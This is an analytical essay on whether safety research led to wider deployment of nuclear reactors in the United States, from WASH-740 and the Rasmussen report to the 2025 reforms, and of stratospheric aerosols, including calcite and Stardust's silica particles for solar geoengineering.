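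Congress asked for the study because it was considering the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what the nuclear industry would have to pay after an accident. Cooper (2012) writes in *Nuclear Safety and Nuclear Economics, Fukushima Reignites the Never-Ending Debate* that reactor vendors had told Washington they would not build without this protection. The Act, passed the same year as the study, capped liability at $560 million, of which the government would pay $500 million. The cap was 8 percent of the property damage in the study's worst case.

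An alarming risk assessment accompanied the removal of liability as a barrier to deployment. The study was meant to estimate for Congress how large the uninsured loss might be. It probably wasn't decisive, since the vendors had made their demand on other grounds and the bill was already pending. The Act mattered a great deal, and it created an externality by leaving other people to bear most of the loss from a very large accident.

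### Larger reactors and the unpublished update

WASH-740 became a favorite of opponents of nuclear power. In 1964 Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for an update, expecting newer safety systems to produce a better result. *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016) reports that the AEC's head of reactor research had warned the committee that the result could be worse. In the update, the worst case rose to perhaps 45,000 deaths because reactors had grown and held more radioactive material.

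The AEC hoped that a low probability would make this number less frightening. One contractor, working from very little operating data, could say only that major accidents would happen no more than once in every 500 years of reactor operation. With 1,000 reactors, that could mean two a year. A second estimate, which relied partly on judgment, ranged from one in 100 million to one in 10 quadrillion. The two estimates differed by a factor of at least 200,000. The AEC's staff considered them useless, and the agency didn't publish the update.

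In 1966, reviewers of two proposed plants realized that a melted core from a reactor this large might burn through its steel vessel and breach the containment building. Until then, the AEC could argue that containment would hold after any accident. Now it had to either require containment that could survive a melted core or argue that the core was very unlikely to melt.

General Electric, which built reactors, favored the second course. It proposed making the emergency cooling system so reliable that designers could assume it would prevent major damage to the core. The AEC rejected an outright trade of weaker containment for better cooling, but its draft design rules moved much closer to one. The 1965 draft required containment to hold even if emergency cooling failed completely. The 1967 draft required only a "substantial margin", along with more backup equipment.

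Reactor safety depended heavily on an emergency cooling system that nobody had tested in a real accident. In January 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) opened hearings on its standards for emergency cooling, which continued into 1973. Opponents accused the AEC of silencing staff who disagreed with it, and even members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy began to talk of breaking up the agency. The hearings led to tighter rules, including a maximum temperature of 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit for the metal tubes that hold the fuel.

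### What the AEC wanted from a new study

Meanwhile, Senator Mike Gravel of Alaska had asked to see the unpublished update. The AEC refused but promised him a new study. In 1972 it recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, to lead the study, and Saul Levine of the AEC's staff managed it day to day.

Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, draws on a notebook that one AEC official kept during the planning. The agency's general manager hoped the study would "bury" WASH-740. Commissioner James Ramey added a comparison with everyday dangers such as cars and elevators, partly for its public relations value. He also resisted any calculation of deaths until he knew the probabilities would be low, and joked that he would be against the study if it showed a single life lost. He gave way in May 1973, after Rasmussen roughly estimated the probability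 of an accident with serious health effects at one in a million. Rasmussen's team had done hardly any of the detailed analysis by then.

Levine instead wanted the method to help regulators settle technical disputes. In one dispute, General Electric had put the chance that a reactor's emergency shutdown would fail when needed at less than one in 400 trillion, while outside experts put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000.

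### How a fault tree works

Rasmussen's team used fault trees, which engineers at Bell Labs had developed in 1962 for a missile program. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backward through its possible causes. If several things must all go wrong together to cause the failure, analysts multiply their probabilities. If any one of them is enough, analysts add the probabilities, which is accurate enough when the numbers are small. The team combined fault trees with event trees, which start with an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and follow what happens as each safety system works or fails.

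Take an invented reactor with two emergency pumps, either of which can cool the core. Both draw their water through the same valve. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, and the valve sticks shut two times in 10,000. Emergency cooling fails if both pumps fail or if the valve sticks:

(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.0002 = 0.0003

If a large pipe breaks once in 1,000 reactor-years, this sequence melts the core three times in ten million reactor-years (0.001 × 0.0003).

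Multiplying the two pumps' failure probabilities is valid only if the pumps fail independently. Suppose one pump failure in ten comes from a maintenance mistake that the crew has made on both pumps. Then the chance of losing both is about 0.0011 instead of 0.0001, and the risk of a melted core is about four times as high. Adding a third pump would hardly help if the same crew maintained it in the same way. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it is one reason multiplying small probabilities can greatly understate the risk.

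The example also shows that the method can produce surprising results. If small leaks happen ten times as often as large breaks and need the same pumps, they contribute ten times as much risk, yet regulators had concentrated on the large breaks.

### The Rasmussen report

The *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also called WASH-1400 or the Rasmussen report, was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of nuclear power. It estimated how likely accidents were and how much harm they would do. The study took three years and cost about $4 million. Before the final version came out, Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which published the study.

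The team put the chance of a core melt at one in 20,000 per reactor per year, about fifty times the one in a million that officials had assumed. Across the 100 reactors that the team expected to be running by about 1980, this meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year. Small leaks, human error and common-cause failures contributed much of the risk.

The team thought, however, that most core melts would do little harm outside the plant. The most likely result was less than one death and under $1 million of damage to other people's property. The team estimated that accidents killing at least ten people would happen about once in 3 million reactor-years, and those killing at least 1,000 about once in 100 million. The worst accident it reported would kill 3,300 people soon afterward, with a probability of about one in a billion.

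The executive summary then compared these numbers with those for other hazards. The estimated chance that an accident at any of the 100 reactors would kill 1,000 or more people was one in a million per year, about the same as for a meteorite. The chance was one in 200 for fires and one in 2,000 for plane crashes. An average American's estimated yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident was one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a car accident.

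These comparisons left out most of the deaths, because they counted only people who would die soon after the accident and not those who would die years later from cancers caused by radiation. In the same summary, the team estimates that an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year would kill fewer than ten people at first and cause about 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. If that rate lasted thirty years, about 5,000 people would die, but the graphs count only the first few deaths. The team rightly noted that it had no comparable long-term data for fires and plane crashes, but those are unlikely to cause nearly as many delayed deaths.

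The team explicitly did not judge whether the risk was acceptable. But Rasmussen defended nuclear safety in *Nuclear power*, an article he wrote for an electricity industry magazine when several states and local governments were considering moratoriums on new plants.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

In 1977 Representative Morris Udall told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that Rasmussen's report had given a misleading impression of certainty. The commission appointed seven experts under the physicist Harold Lewis, who reported in 1978. They praised the method and thought it should play a larger part in regulation. But they found that Rasmussen's team had understated its uncertainties considerably, had been too optimistic about evacuation, and had not dealt properly with earthquakes, fires and human error. The team had also studied only two reactors in detail. *The Reactor Safety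 Study*, a short official history by the commission, quotes the reviewers' complaint about the "soothing tones" of the executive summary.

The commission withdrew its support for that summary in January 1979. For its staff, this made the whole method look disreputable.

Two months later a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve had stuck open and let cooling water escape, and the operators, misled by their instruments, shut off pumps they needed. Rasmussen's team had studied reactors of different designs and had not predicted this exact sequence. But it had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of core melts, and it had expected the containment building to keep in most of the radioactivity, which it did. Official inquiries called for more use of risk assessment, and the method regained support.

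The accident also gives a rough check on the one-in-20,000 estimate. American commercial reactors had accumulated about 540 reactor-years by the end of 1978, going by the yearly counts in the Energy Information Administration's *Annual Energy Review 2003*. If the estimate was right, the chance of a core melt by then was less than 3 percent. One accident can't establish a rate, but this one suggests that the true risk in the 1970s was higher than Rasmussen's team thought.

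### Did the studies lead to more reactors?

The Energy Information Administration's figures show when utilities ordered reactors and when they cancelled them.

| Years | Orders | Cancellations | Construction permits | Safety studies and related events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1953–56 | 5 | 0 | 4 | None |
| 1957–64 | 17 | 0 | 16 | WASH-740 and the Price-Anderson Act (1957) |
| 1965–71 | 116 | 0 | 64 | Unpublished update (1965); weaker containment rule in draft (1967) |
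| 1972–74 | 108 | 16 | 45 | Hearings on emergency cooling; draft of WASH-1400 (August 1974) |
| 1975–78 | 13 | 37 | 46 | Final WASH-1400 (October 1975); Lewis review (1978) |
| 1979–2003 | 0 | 71 | 2 | Three Mile Island (March 1979) |

WASH-1400 can't have caused the expansion. Utilities had placed 246 of their 259 orders by the end of 1974. Orders peaked at 42 in 1973, then fell to 28 in 1974 and 4 in 1975. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty* (1984), by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reported that no reactor ordered after 1974 was operating or still under active construction. Judging by these dates, the published study led to no new reactors in its first decade.

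The Reactor Safety Study could have had an effect before it came out. In September 1973 Rasmussen told the Joint Committee that he expected his results to be "fairly favorable" to nuclear power. The Environmental Protection Agency was also pressing the AEC to explain why its environmental reviews left out the worst accidents, and the AEC responded by writing in those reviews that the coming study would deal with them. This may have spared some plants a delay, and regulators issued 23 construction permits in 1974, the most since 1968. But the study doesn't explain why utilities wanted the plants, because orders had already risen from 14 in 1970 to 38 in 1972, the year it began.

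The study may also have protected existing reactors and those under construction. Several states held votes on banning or restricting nuclear power, and by 1984 none had passed a measure that would have closed an operating plant. Rasmussen's numbers were useful to the side that won, but no one knows how many votes they changed.

A better candidate for a causal link is the 1967 containment decision, which involved an argument about probability but no published study. Utilities ordered 49 reactors in 1966 and 1967. If the AEC had required containment that could survive a melted core, those plants and later ones would have cost more, and utilities might have ordered fewer or smaller ones. Withholding the 1965 update could also have mattered. If the AEC had announced a worst case of 45,000 deaths just before the first large wave of orders, some of the local opposition that emerged around 1970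 might have come earlier. If so, utilities built reactors partly because safety research stayed unpublished, the reverse of the usual worry about risk compensation.

### Costs, demand and oil

Safety findings seem to have done more to slow nuclear power than to speed it up. Cooper, a critic of nuclear power, analyzed data on 251 planned or built reactors. Stricter safety regulation, the most consistent factor in his results, was associated with a lower chance that a utility would finish a reactor, longer construction and higher cost. The last reactors of that generation cost ten times the first estimates.

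His analysis can't fully separate the effect of safety rules from that of other changes in the 1970s, because the rules multiplied while interest rates rose and demand weakened. Costs also depended on how well each company managed its project, even under the same federal regulator. The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out that Duke Power finished a reactor in North Carolina for $900 per kilowatt, less than a third of the cost of the Shoreham plant in New York.

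Weak demand is probably the best explanation for the sudden drop in orders. American electricity use had been growing by about 7 percent a year, and utilities ordered plants on the assumption that this would continue. After the oil embargo of October 1973 raised energy prices and brought on a recession, electricity use barely grew in 1974, and utilities that had expected to need a new reactor in ten years no longer did. Weak demand and rising interest rates outweighed the advantage that expensive oil should have given reactors over oil-fired plants. Reactors are especially exposed to high interest rates because their owners borrow most of the money years before selling any electricity.

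Demand for reactors began to collapse before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which made the collapse worse. By the end of 1978, utilities had already cancelled 53 reactors, and they had placed only 13 orders in four years.

### When safety analysis becomes permission

After 1979 the link between safety research and the use of nuclear power is easier to trace, because regulators began using risk estimates in their decisions. Levine had noticed soon after WASH-1400 that some rules were stricter than the risk justified and others were not strict enough. A regulator who acts on this will tighten some rules and relax others.

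Some safety rules did get tighter. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all electric power at a plant as an important danger, and in 1988 the commission adopted a rule to address it. In 1995 it decided to use risk assessment in all regulatory matters where the methods and data were good enough. In 1998 it issued guidance on how owners could use risk estimates when asking to change the terms of their licence. Under this guidance, the commission will generally consider a change that raises the estimated chance of core damage by less than one in a million per reactor-year, provided that the plant keeps adequate safety margins and backup protection. An owner whose plant has become safer can therefore trade a little of the gain for lower costs or more output, which is a form of risk compensation with an official limit.

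The limit's usefulness depends on how accurate the risk estimate is. In its 1990 study of five plants, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission found types of failure that Rasmussen's team had not fully recognized, and advised caution about any estimate of core damage below one in 100,000 per reactor-year. The 1998 guidance allows changes a tenth that size. Even so, an analyst who leaves something out of both the "before" and "after" calculations may get the difference about right, unless the change affects the part left out.

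Regulators can also permit reactors to run for longer. The first licences ran for up to 40 years, and owners can apply to extend them by 20 years at a time. To get an extension, an owner mainly has to show that it can manage aging equipment. Risk assessment also helps to identify worthwhile safety improvements. The Energy Information Administration lists ten reactors that received extensions in 2011, including Kewaunee in Wisconsin and Vermont Yankee. Both had closed by the end of 2014 because they were losing money, even though the extensions had removed the licensing barrier.

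Owners can also ask to run a reactor at higher power, which the industry calls an uprate. The rules that came out of the hearings on emergency cooling required owners to analyze accidents as if the reactor were running at 102 percent of its licensed power, to allow for errors in measuring the power. In 2000 the commission let owners with more accurate instruments use a smaller allowance, and many of them raised their power by between 1 and 2 percent. Measuring the power more accurately, a simple form of risk assessment, led directly to more output. Other uprates have raised power by as much as 20 percent, usually with new equipment. A reactor at higher power contains more radioactive material and produces more heat after shutdown, so an uprate reduces the safety margin unless the owner adds protection elsewhere.

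Most of the growth in output came from running reactors for more of the year. Between 1990 and 2003, the number of American reactors fell from 112 to 104, while the electricity they produced rose by 32 percent. The reactors went from producing 66 percent of their maximum output to 88 percent. Risk assessment played some part by helping owners justify repairing safety equipment without shutting down. Whether this counts as more use depends on whether use is measured in electricity or in reactors. If the chance of a meltdown per reactor-year stayed the same, the risk per unit of electricity fell by about 30 percent, and the total risk fell slightly because there were fewer reactors.

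### Emergency planning zones

The evacuation rules go back to WASH-1400. In 1978 a federal task force used the study's accident estimates, which critics had called too reassuring, to recommend detailed emergency plans for everyone within about 10 miles of a reactor. The commission adopted that distance after Three Mile Island, and the resulting requirement made plants harder to open.

Disputes over evacuation planning could stop a nuclear plant from opening. At Shoreham on Long Island, Suffolk County decided that residents could not evacuate safely and refused to take part in an evacuation plan. The plant received a full-power licence in April 1989 but shut down permanently two months later under a deal between its owner and the state.

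Companies developing small reactors argue that their designs don't need a 10-mile zone, since a smaller core contains less radioactive material and may cool itself without pumps. The commission accepted this argument in a November 2023 rule. For small and other new types of reactor, the zone can now cover only the area where people might receive more than 10 millisieverts of radiation within 96 hours, taking into account how likely each accident is. That dose is about three years of natural background radiation in the United States. If the whole area lies inside the plant's fence, the commission doesn't require a dedicated off-site plan.

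A circle with a 10-mile radius covers 314 square miles, so the rule could open up many sites near towns and factories. It allows more deployment in return for lower risk per reactor, which could well be worthwhile. But the calculation covers designs with little or no operating history, and an evacuation plan is most valuable when the calculation is wrong. The rule also allows more people to live close to each reactor, which offsets part of the benefit of a smaller core.

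### The reforms ordered in 2025

Executive Order 14300, which President Trump signed in May 2025, goes further than any earlier reform. It directs the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on applications for new reactors within 18 months and on applications to keep existing ones running within a year. It also calls for a wholesale revision of the commission's rules, including the assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation carries some risk. The final rules are due in November 2026. The order limits the commission's independent committee of safety advisers, which pressed the containment problem in 1966, to the work the law requires. The order has such priority that essential work on it would continue during a lapse in government funding, along with critical health and safety functions, according to a commission notice.

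The order's stated goal is to raise nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050. *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World* (Dalton, 2025) puts the 2024 figure at nearly 97 gigawatts from 94 reactors. If the new reactors were about the same size as the old ones, the risk per reactor-year would have to fall by about three-quarters to keep the total risk of accidents level. That may be achievable. When asked what would happen with 1,000 reactors, Rasmussen's team declined to multiply its estimate by 1,000, saying that later designs would be safer. But the reduction has to come from better engineering and operation. Faster decisions don't make reactors safer, and a more permissive dose limit would legalize higher exposures without reducing their effects on people.

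Unlike the earlier reforms, the order mostly starts from how much nuclear power the government wants to deploy. It does rely on some safety evidence, for example by offering a quicker path to approval for designs that the Defense or Energy Department has already tested. But the government wants more reactors mainly because of electricity demand and national security, so safety research can't explain the whole push.

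### Nuclear power compared with coal

Rasmussen's team compared the risks of reactors with those of meteorites and plane crashes, but a utility that decides against a reactor still needs another source of electricity. In the 1970s and 1980s that was largely coal. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that coal alone could meet every plausible growth in demand, though burning it would cause acid rain and emit carbon dioxide. Cooper, who is on the other side of the argument, has data that support this. He found that utilities added more fossil-fuel capacity in those decades than the nuclear capacity they cancelled.

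Burning coal kills people even without accidents, because fine particles from its smoke cause heart and lung disease. In a 2007 article in *The Lancet*, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that coal power in Europe causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, nearly all from air pollution, while nuclear power causes less than 0.1. A large reactor produces about eight terawatt-hours a year, so at these rates, replacing one with coal would cause about 200 more deaths a year.

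The nuclear figure might be far too low, because the worst accident may not have happened yet. One can test this without knowing how likely that accident is, by working out how often it would have to happen for nuclear power to be as deadly as coal. CCNR's *All About Meltdowns*, from a Canadian group that campaigns against nuclear power, highlights the worst case in WASH-1400, which was 3,300 early deaths and about 45,000 fatal cancers later on. American reactors produced 764 terawatt-hours in 2003, and producing the same electricity from coal at the European rate would have killed about 19,000 people. To match that, an accident as bad as the worst case would have to happen somewhere in the United States every two and a half years, which is far more often than even Rasmussen's harshest critics suggested. If pollution controls made coal ten times cleaner, it would have to happen every 25 years.

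If a safety study had persuaded utilities to build reactors instead of coal plants, it would very probably have saved lives, even though it would have raised the total risk of reactor accidents. The same reasoning counts against safety rules that make reactors so expensive that utilities choose coal.

The critics have two good replies. The first is that early worst-case estimates have not held up well. A 1982 study by Sandia National Laboratories (reproduced by CCNR) put the peak number of early deaths for one reactor near Pittsburgh at 19,000, almost six times the highest figure in WASH-1400. The second is that accidents do other harm besides killing people. The most expensive accident that Rasmussen's team considered would cost $14 billion, or around $60 billion in 2011 prices, with a probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. Cooper cites estimates of up to $250 billion for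 the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, where three reactors melted down and the government had to evacuate large numbers of people. A count of deaths per terawatt-hour leaves out almost all of this harm, and because liability is capped, the owner's accounts may leave it out too.

The other reply is that a new reactor today may take the place of other low-carbon sources. Cooper argues that reactors are expensive even compared with those sources. The two newest American reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, began commercial operation in 2023 and 2024, years late and at a total cost of more than $30 billion. If wind, solar power or better insulation would have supplied or saved more electricity for the same money, and sooner, then building reactors instead keeps coal and gas plants running longer.

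## Safer aerosols for solar geoengineering

Solar geoengineering means cooling the Earth by reflecting some sunlight away. The main proposal, stratospheric aerosol injection, would use aircraft to spread reflective particles through the upper atmosphere. Nobody has done this on a scale that could affect the climate, so the total risk from deployment is still zero, as it was for the gassiest coal seams before the safety lamp allowed miners to work them. Most plans assume sulfate particles, which have known side effects. Researchers have spent more than a decade looking for less harmful alternatives, and since 2023 a company has been developing new particles to sell to governments.

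### What sulfate would do

Large volcanic eruptions show that the basic idea works. When Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in 1991, it sent millions of tons of sulfur dioxide into the stratosphere, which starts 16 or 17 kilometers above the tropics. The gas turned into tiny droplets of sulfuric acid, called sulfate aerosol. These scattered some sunlight back to space, and the planet cooled by about half a degree Celsius for more than a year. Rain soon washes particles out of the lower atmosphere, but it doesn't form in the stratosphere, so droplets there last about a year and a cooling program would have to keep replacing them.

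Scientists measure the effect as radiative forcing, the change in the balance between energy entering and leaving the top of the atmosphere. Waxman, Spector and colleagues (2026) estimate in *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* that reflecting about 1 percent of sunlight would offset the greenhouse gases people have added since 1850. That requires a forcing of roughly −2.5 watts per square meter.

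Sulfate droplets damage the ozone layer by giving chlorine compounds a surface to react on. Old refrigerants and spray propellants left a lot of chlorine in the stratosphere, but most of it is in compounds such as hydrogen chloride, which don't attack ozone. Reactions on the droplets turn these compounds into forms of chlorine that destroy ozone. Other reactions on the droplets use up nitrogen oxides, which would otherwise bind the chlorine again.

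Sulfuric acid also absorbs infrared radiation rising from the Earth, which warms the lower stratosphere. The warming alters winds and rainfall below and lets more water vapor into the stratosphere, where it leads to further ozone loss.

### What a better particle can't fix

The material the particles are made of affects ozone loss, stratospheric heating, and any harm to people who breathe the particles in once they sink to the ground. A different material could reduce all three.

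Sunlight drives evaporation, so blocking sunlight to cancel greenhouse warming can restore the planet's old average temperature without restoring its old rainfall. *A Risk-Based Framework for Assessing the Effectiveness of Stratospheric Aerosol Geoengineering* (Ferraro, Charlton-Perez and Highwood, 2014) compared two simulations in which carbon dioxide had quadrupled. One cancelled the warming with sulfate, and the other by dimming the sun, which is roughly what a perfect particle would do. The risk of a substantial change in rainfall was greater than from the carbon dioxide alone over 42 percent of the Earth's surface with sulfate, compared with 10 percent with a dimmer sun. These figures come from one model and an extreme amount of warming, but they suggest that a better particle could avoid much, though not all, of the rainfall risk.

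Any particle carries a risk of abrupt warming, known as termination shock, if injection stops. *From Particles to Policy* (Yahav, Spector and colleagues, 2026) points out that the cooling would disappear within one to three years while the greenhouse gases remained. The shock would be worse the more warming the particles had been offsetting, so the risk grows with use. A particle that falls out of the air quickly doesn't solve the problem, because it lets operators end the cooling sooner if something goes wrong but also gives them less time to restart after an accidental interruption.

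Geoengineering could also weaken the pressure to cut emissions. The climate scientist Jessica Wan says this fear helped make the subject taboo (O'Callaghan 2026, *'It's extremely controversial'*). A safer particle might add to the problem by making emissions cuts look less urgent. Frank Keutsch, a Harvard chemist who worked on safer particles, compared geoengineering to taking painkillers, which don't treat the cause of a disease and may do more harm than good (*Mitigating the risk of geoengineering*, 2016).

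Countries may disagree about how much to cool the planet. Yahav and colleagues give the example of a tropical country worried about its monsoon and an Arctic one worried about melting permafrost. A country that injects too much aerosol might benefit while harming others, which is an externality between states. Geoengineering could also become a form of rivalry. Lazard (2026), in *Planetary Power*, argues that governments and companies increasingly seem to pursue these technologies to gain a strategic edge.

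### Alumina, diamond and calcite

Weisenstein, Keith and Dykema (2015), in *Solar geoengineering using solid aerosol in the stratosphere*, modeled how particles of alumina and diamond drift, clump together and collide with natural sulfate droplets. Both materials bend light more strongly than sulfuric acid, so they could produce the same cooling with less surface for chemical reactions. In one run, 4 million tons of alumina a year produced a forcing of −1.2 watts per square meter, with very little clumping.

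For the same cooling, the solid particles destroyed less ozone and heated the stratosphere less than sulfate did. But sulfate coated nearly all the alumina outside the tropics, which could make its surface behave much like that of a sulfate droplet. Researchers also had few measurements of how gases react on bare alumina. Weisenstein and her colleagues therefore considered the ozone result very uncertain.

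A year later the same group tried the opposite approach. Instead of avoiding reactions, they looked for a particle that would react in a useful way. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, described how Keutsch went through the periodic table, ruled out the toxic elements and the rare metals, and ended up with what he called an antacid for the stratosphere. This was calcite, the form of calcium carbonate found in limestone. It neutralizes acids, including the hydrogen chloride that holds much of the stratosphere's chlorine:

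CaCO₃ + 2 HCl → CaCl₂ + H₂O + CO₂

The chlorine ends up in a solid salt, where it can't attack ozone, and it falls out of the stratosphere with the particle. Calcite neutralizes nitric and sulfuric acid in a similar way.

Keith, Weisenstein and colleagues calculated in *Stratospheric solar geoengineering without ozone loss* (2016) that 2.1 million tons of calcite a year would produce a forcing of −1 watt per square meter and thicken the ozone layer by 3.8 percent. Calcite would heat the lower stratosphere about a tenth as much as sulfate giving the same cooling. Ozone loss is one of the main objections to geoengineering, so if the model was right, calcite's effect on ozone would be an argument for it.

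### Calcite in the laboratory

The ozone figure depended on how fast acids react with calcite in cold, thin air, which few researchers had measured. A 2018 review, *Evaluating climate geoengineering proposals in the context of the Paris Agreement*, listed calcite's possible benefits but described its chemistry in the stratosphere as poorly understood. In 2019, *Unanticipated Side Effects of Stratospheric Albedo Modification Proposals* reported that calcite and stratospheric acids form a more complicated mixture than the model had allowed for, including liquid and water-bearing phases that can lead to ozone loss. The particles might also seed ice clouds, which would change the amount of cooling.

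Zhen Dai, a doctoral student at Harvard, then tested calcite with Keith, Keutsch and Weisenstein. They exposed it to several gases at stratospheric temperatures and measured the uptake coefficient, the share of gas molecules that stick or react when they hit a surface. Uptake fell sharply as the particles aged, probably because a crust of salt covered the fresh mineral. With the measured values in the model, the simulated ozone layer became up to 3 percent thinner, whereas the earlier assumptions had made it up to 27 percent thicker in the same scenario.

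So calcite would do little to repair the ozone layer, though Dai told Harvard SEAS that its side effects on ozone could be small. Keutsch thought calcite would almost certainly react less than sulfate, but said its reactivity in the stratosphere was unknown.

Research meant to reduce a risk can therefore undermine a hopeful safety claim as well as produce one. In Trammell's model of a single developer, overestimating safety does far more damage than underestimating it. A government that had started injecting calcite based on the 2016 model would have overestimated its safety. The Harvard group found the error with a laboratory test and published it, even though they had proposed calcite themselves.

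Dykema, Keith and colleagues (2014) argued in *Stratospheric controlled perturbation experiment* that laboratory tests and computer models could not reveal chemistry that nobody knew about, and proposed a small balloon experiment. Harvard planned to test the balloon over Sweden in June 2021 without releasing any particles. Public opposition stopped the flight, even though the particle was promising and the physical risk was negligible. Harvard ended the project in 2024.

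### Stardust's particles

The physicists Yanai Yedvab, Amyad Spector and Eli Waxman founded Stardust Solutions in March 2023. According to Green Prophet's *Stardust's solar geoengineered $10 billion plan to blot out the sun* (2026), Yedvab and Spector had worked as nuclear physicists for the Israeli government. Young's *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reports that the company has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers. It therefore has a financial interest in how safe its particles look to governments.

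Stardust kept its materials secret until May 2026. *Composite sub-micron solid particles* (Spector, Kislev et al., 2026) describes two designs. The more advanced is a sphere of amorphous silica about half a micrometer across, with a thin coating that repels water and acid. Amorphous silica is a glassy material that food companies use to keep salt from caking, and it lacks the crystal structure of the quartz dust that causes lung disease in miners. The other design has a calcium carbonate (calcite) core inside a silica shell. The core absorbs little infrared, and the shell is meant to protect it from acids. The particle would therefore have the low heating of calcite without relying on calcite's chemistry.

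The company has also proposed safety limits. Waxman and colleagues would allow a change in the ozone layer of at most 1 Dobson unit, or about 0.3 percent of its usual thickness, over most of the globe. They would also limit heating of the tropical lower stratosphere to 1.5 degrees Celsius, which is comparable to the heating after Pinatubo. They accept that governments should set such limits. The ozone limit is stricter than needed to stay within natural variation, but it is slightly below the smallest trend that current instruments can detect, so regulators would need laboratory data and models as well as ozone measurements to tell whether a program was complying.

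Some of Stardust's claims go further than its own papers. E&E News' *A closely guarded plan to cool Earth is revealed* quotes a company summary that describes the silica particle as "fully bio-safe" and manufacturable at scale today. But Spector and colleagues write that manufacturers currently produce hundreds of tons a year by the process they used. A program offsetting most of the warming so far would need about 10 million tons a year, at least 10,000 times as much. World output of precipitated silica, a cheaper related material, is a little over 3 million tons a year. The company's plan for scaling up does not show that it can make the particles at scale now. *Engineering and logistical concerns add practical limitations to stratospheric aerosol injection strategies*, by Hack, McNeill and colleagues, warns more generally that most modeling assumes ideal deployment conditions.

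The health claim has better support. Toxicologists have studied the inhalation of similar silica, and Spector and colleagues estimate that releasing 10 million tons a year would add about 0.3 micrograms per cubic meter to the air at ground level. That is about a hundredth of the fine-particle pollution people breathe now. The estimate is a global average, so some places would get more.

Heating remains a problem for silica, the particle Stardust has tested most. Silica absorbs enough infrared that it would reach the company's own heating limit before achieving the full 1 percent reflection. Stardust hopes to pass that level with its calcium carbonate design, but it had not yet made those particles at the right size.

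### What the tests show so far

Stardust's chemists exposed treated silica to as much ultraviolet light as it would receive in about 54 weeks in the lower stratosphere, and to roughly a year's worth of ozone. The coating survived, and drops of water and concentrated sulfuric acid still beaded up on it instead of spreading. In spray tests, between 50 and 85 percent of the treated powder by mass came out as particles smaller than a micrometer. The rest came out as larger clumps, which reflect light less efficiently and fall sooner.

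The company's scientists also found that the silica took up very little of the gases involved in ozone loss. Solar Geoengineering Updates (2026), a newsletter, described this result as applying to conditions in the lower stratosphere. But in SRM360's *Stardust Reveals Its Particles for Climate Cooling*, a collection of expert reactions, the aerosol scientist Ali Akherati says the measurements took place at room temperature, where reactions behave very differently.

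Akherati also expects the particles to collide with natural sulfate droplets and end up with a sulfate surface, as the alumina did in the 2015 model. The coating is supposed to prevent this, and most of the ozone claim depends on whether it still does after a year of collisions at −60°C. Drops beading on a glass slide are encouraging, but they don't show how the coating would hold up under those conditions.

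Other scientists gave mixed reactions. Keith liked the work on coatings but thought the spraying method was still a few orders of magnitude short of practical deployment. Daniele Visioni of Cornell University called the company overconfident and pointed out that scientists had already studied both materials. Sandro Vattioni of ETH Zurich found many of the ideas promising but thought Stardust was concentrating on surface chemistry when heating was the more serious drawback of sulfate.

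An anonymous referee was much harsher about one of Stardust's modeling papers. In *Review of “Solid-particle stratospheric aerosol injection”* (2026), the referee advised the journal not to publish the paper and doubted that silica is chemically inert. The referee also objected that Stardust had simulated 20 million tons a year and scaled the results down in proportion, although smaller amounts would probably clump less. The referee openly disapproves of the company, but this objection holds regardless.

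Keith also questions whether sulfate needs replacing, at least at first. He argues that its direct risks would be surprisingly small in the early stages, and that a new particle carries a larger risk of surprises because it hasn't already been tested in nature. In September 2026, La Capital's *Una empresa ofrece salvar al planeta del calentamiento global* quoted him as saying that Stardust was greatly exaggerating when it expressed confidence that its risks were lower than sulfur's. His doubts carry weight because he spent years working on alternatives to sulfate. If he is right, the new particles offer little extra safety for now, and they could increase use mainly by making people believe that the danger has fallen.

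### Outdoor tests and the case to governments

It isn't clear when Stardust will test its particles outdoors. IO+'s *Serious concerns about Stardust's sunlight-reflecting particles* (2026) reported in March that the company planned to start as early as April. In May, SRM360's *Outdoor Experiments* listed the status, place and dates of its tests as undisclosed. La Capital reported in September that Stardust had done only laboratory tests.

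Yahav and colleagues, three of whom work for Stardust, call deployment premature and propose four stages of testing. The first would involve tiny releases under national environmental rules. In the second, two or three countries would release labeled particles and try to identify each other's particles in samples from the stratosphere. In the third, more countries would practice enforcing an agreement, with one deliberately breaking it. Only the fourth, a large test or pilot program, might detectably affect the climate, and it would need governments in charge.

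Solid particles that promise to be safer in use than sulfate are also easier to start testing. The stratosphere already contains so much sulfate that a small sulfate experiment is hard to detect, whereas engineered particles are easy to distinguish from what is already there and can carry trace elements that identify each batch.

But small tests can't answer the questions about climate. Waxman and colleagues accept this and want an intermediate pilot that is large enough for instruments to measure its effect on the Earth's energy balance directly. They put the necessary forcing at about 0.3 watts per square meter. At the company's estimate of 0.25 watts per square meter for every million tons, that means injecting about 1.2 million tons a year. A pilot of that size would be hard to distinguish from deployment, which is one reason critics think geoengineering research could gradually lead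 to deployment.

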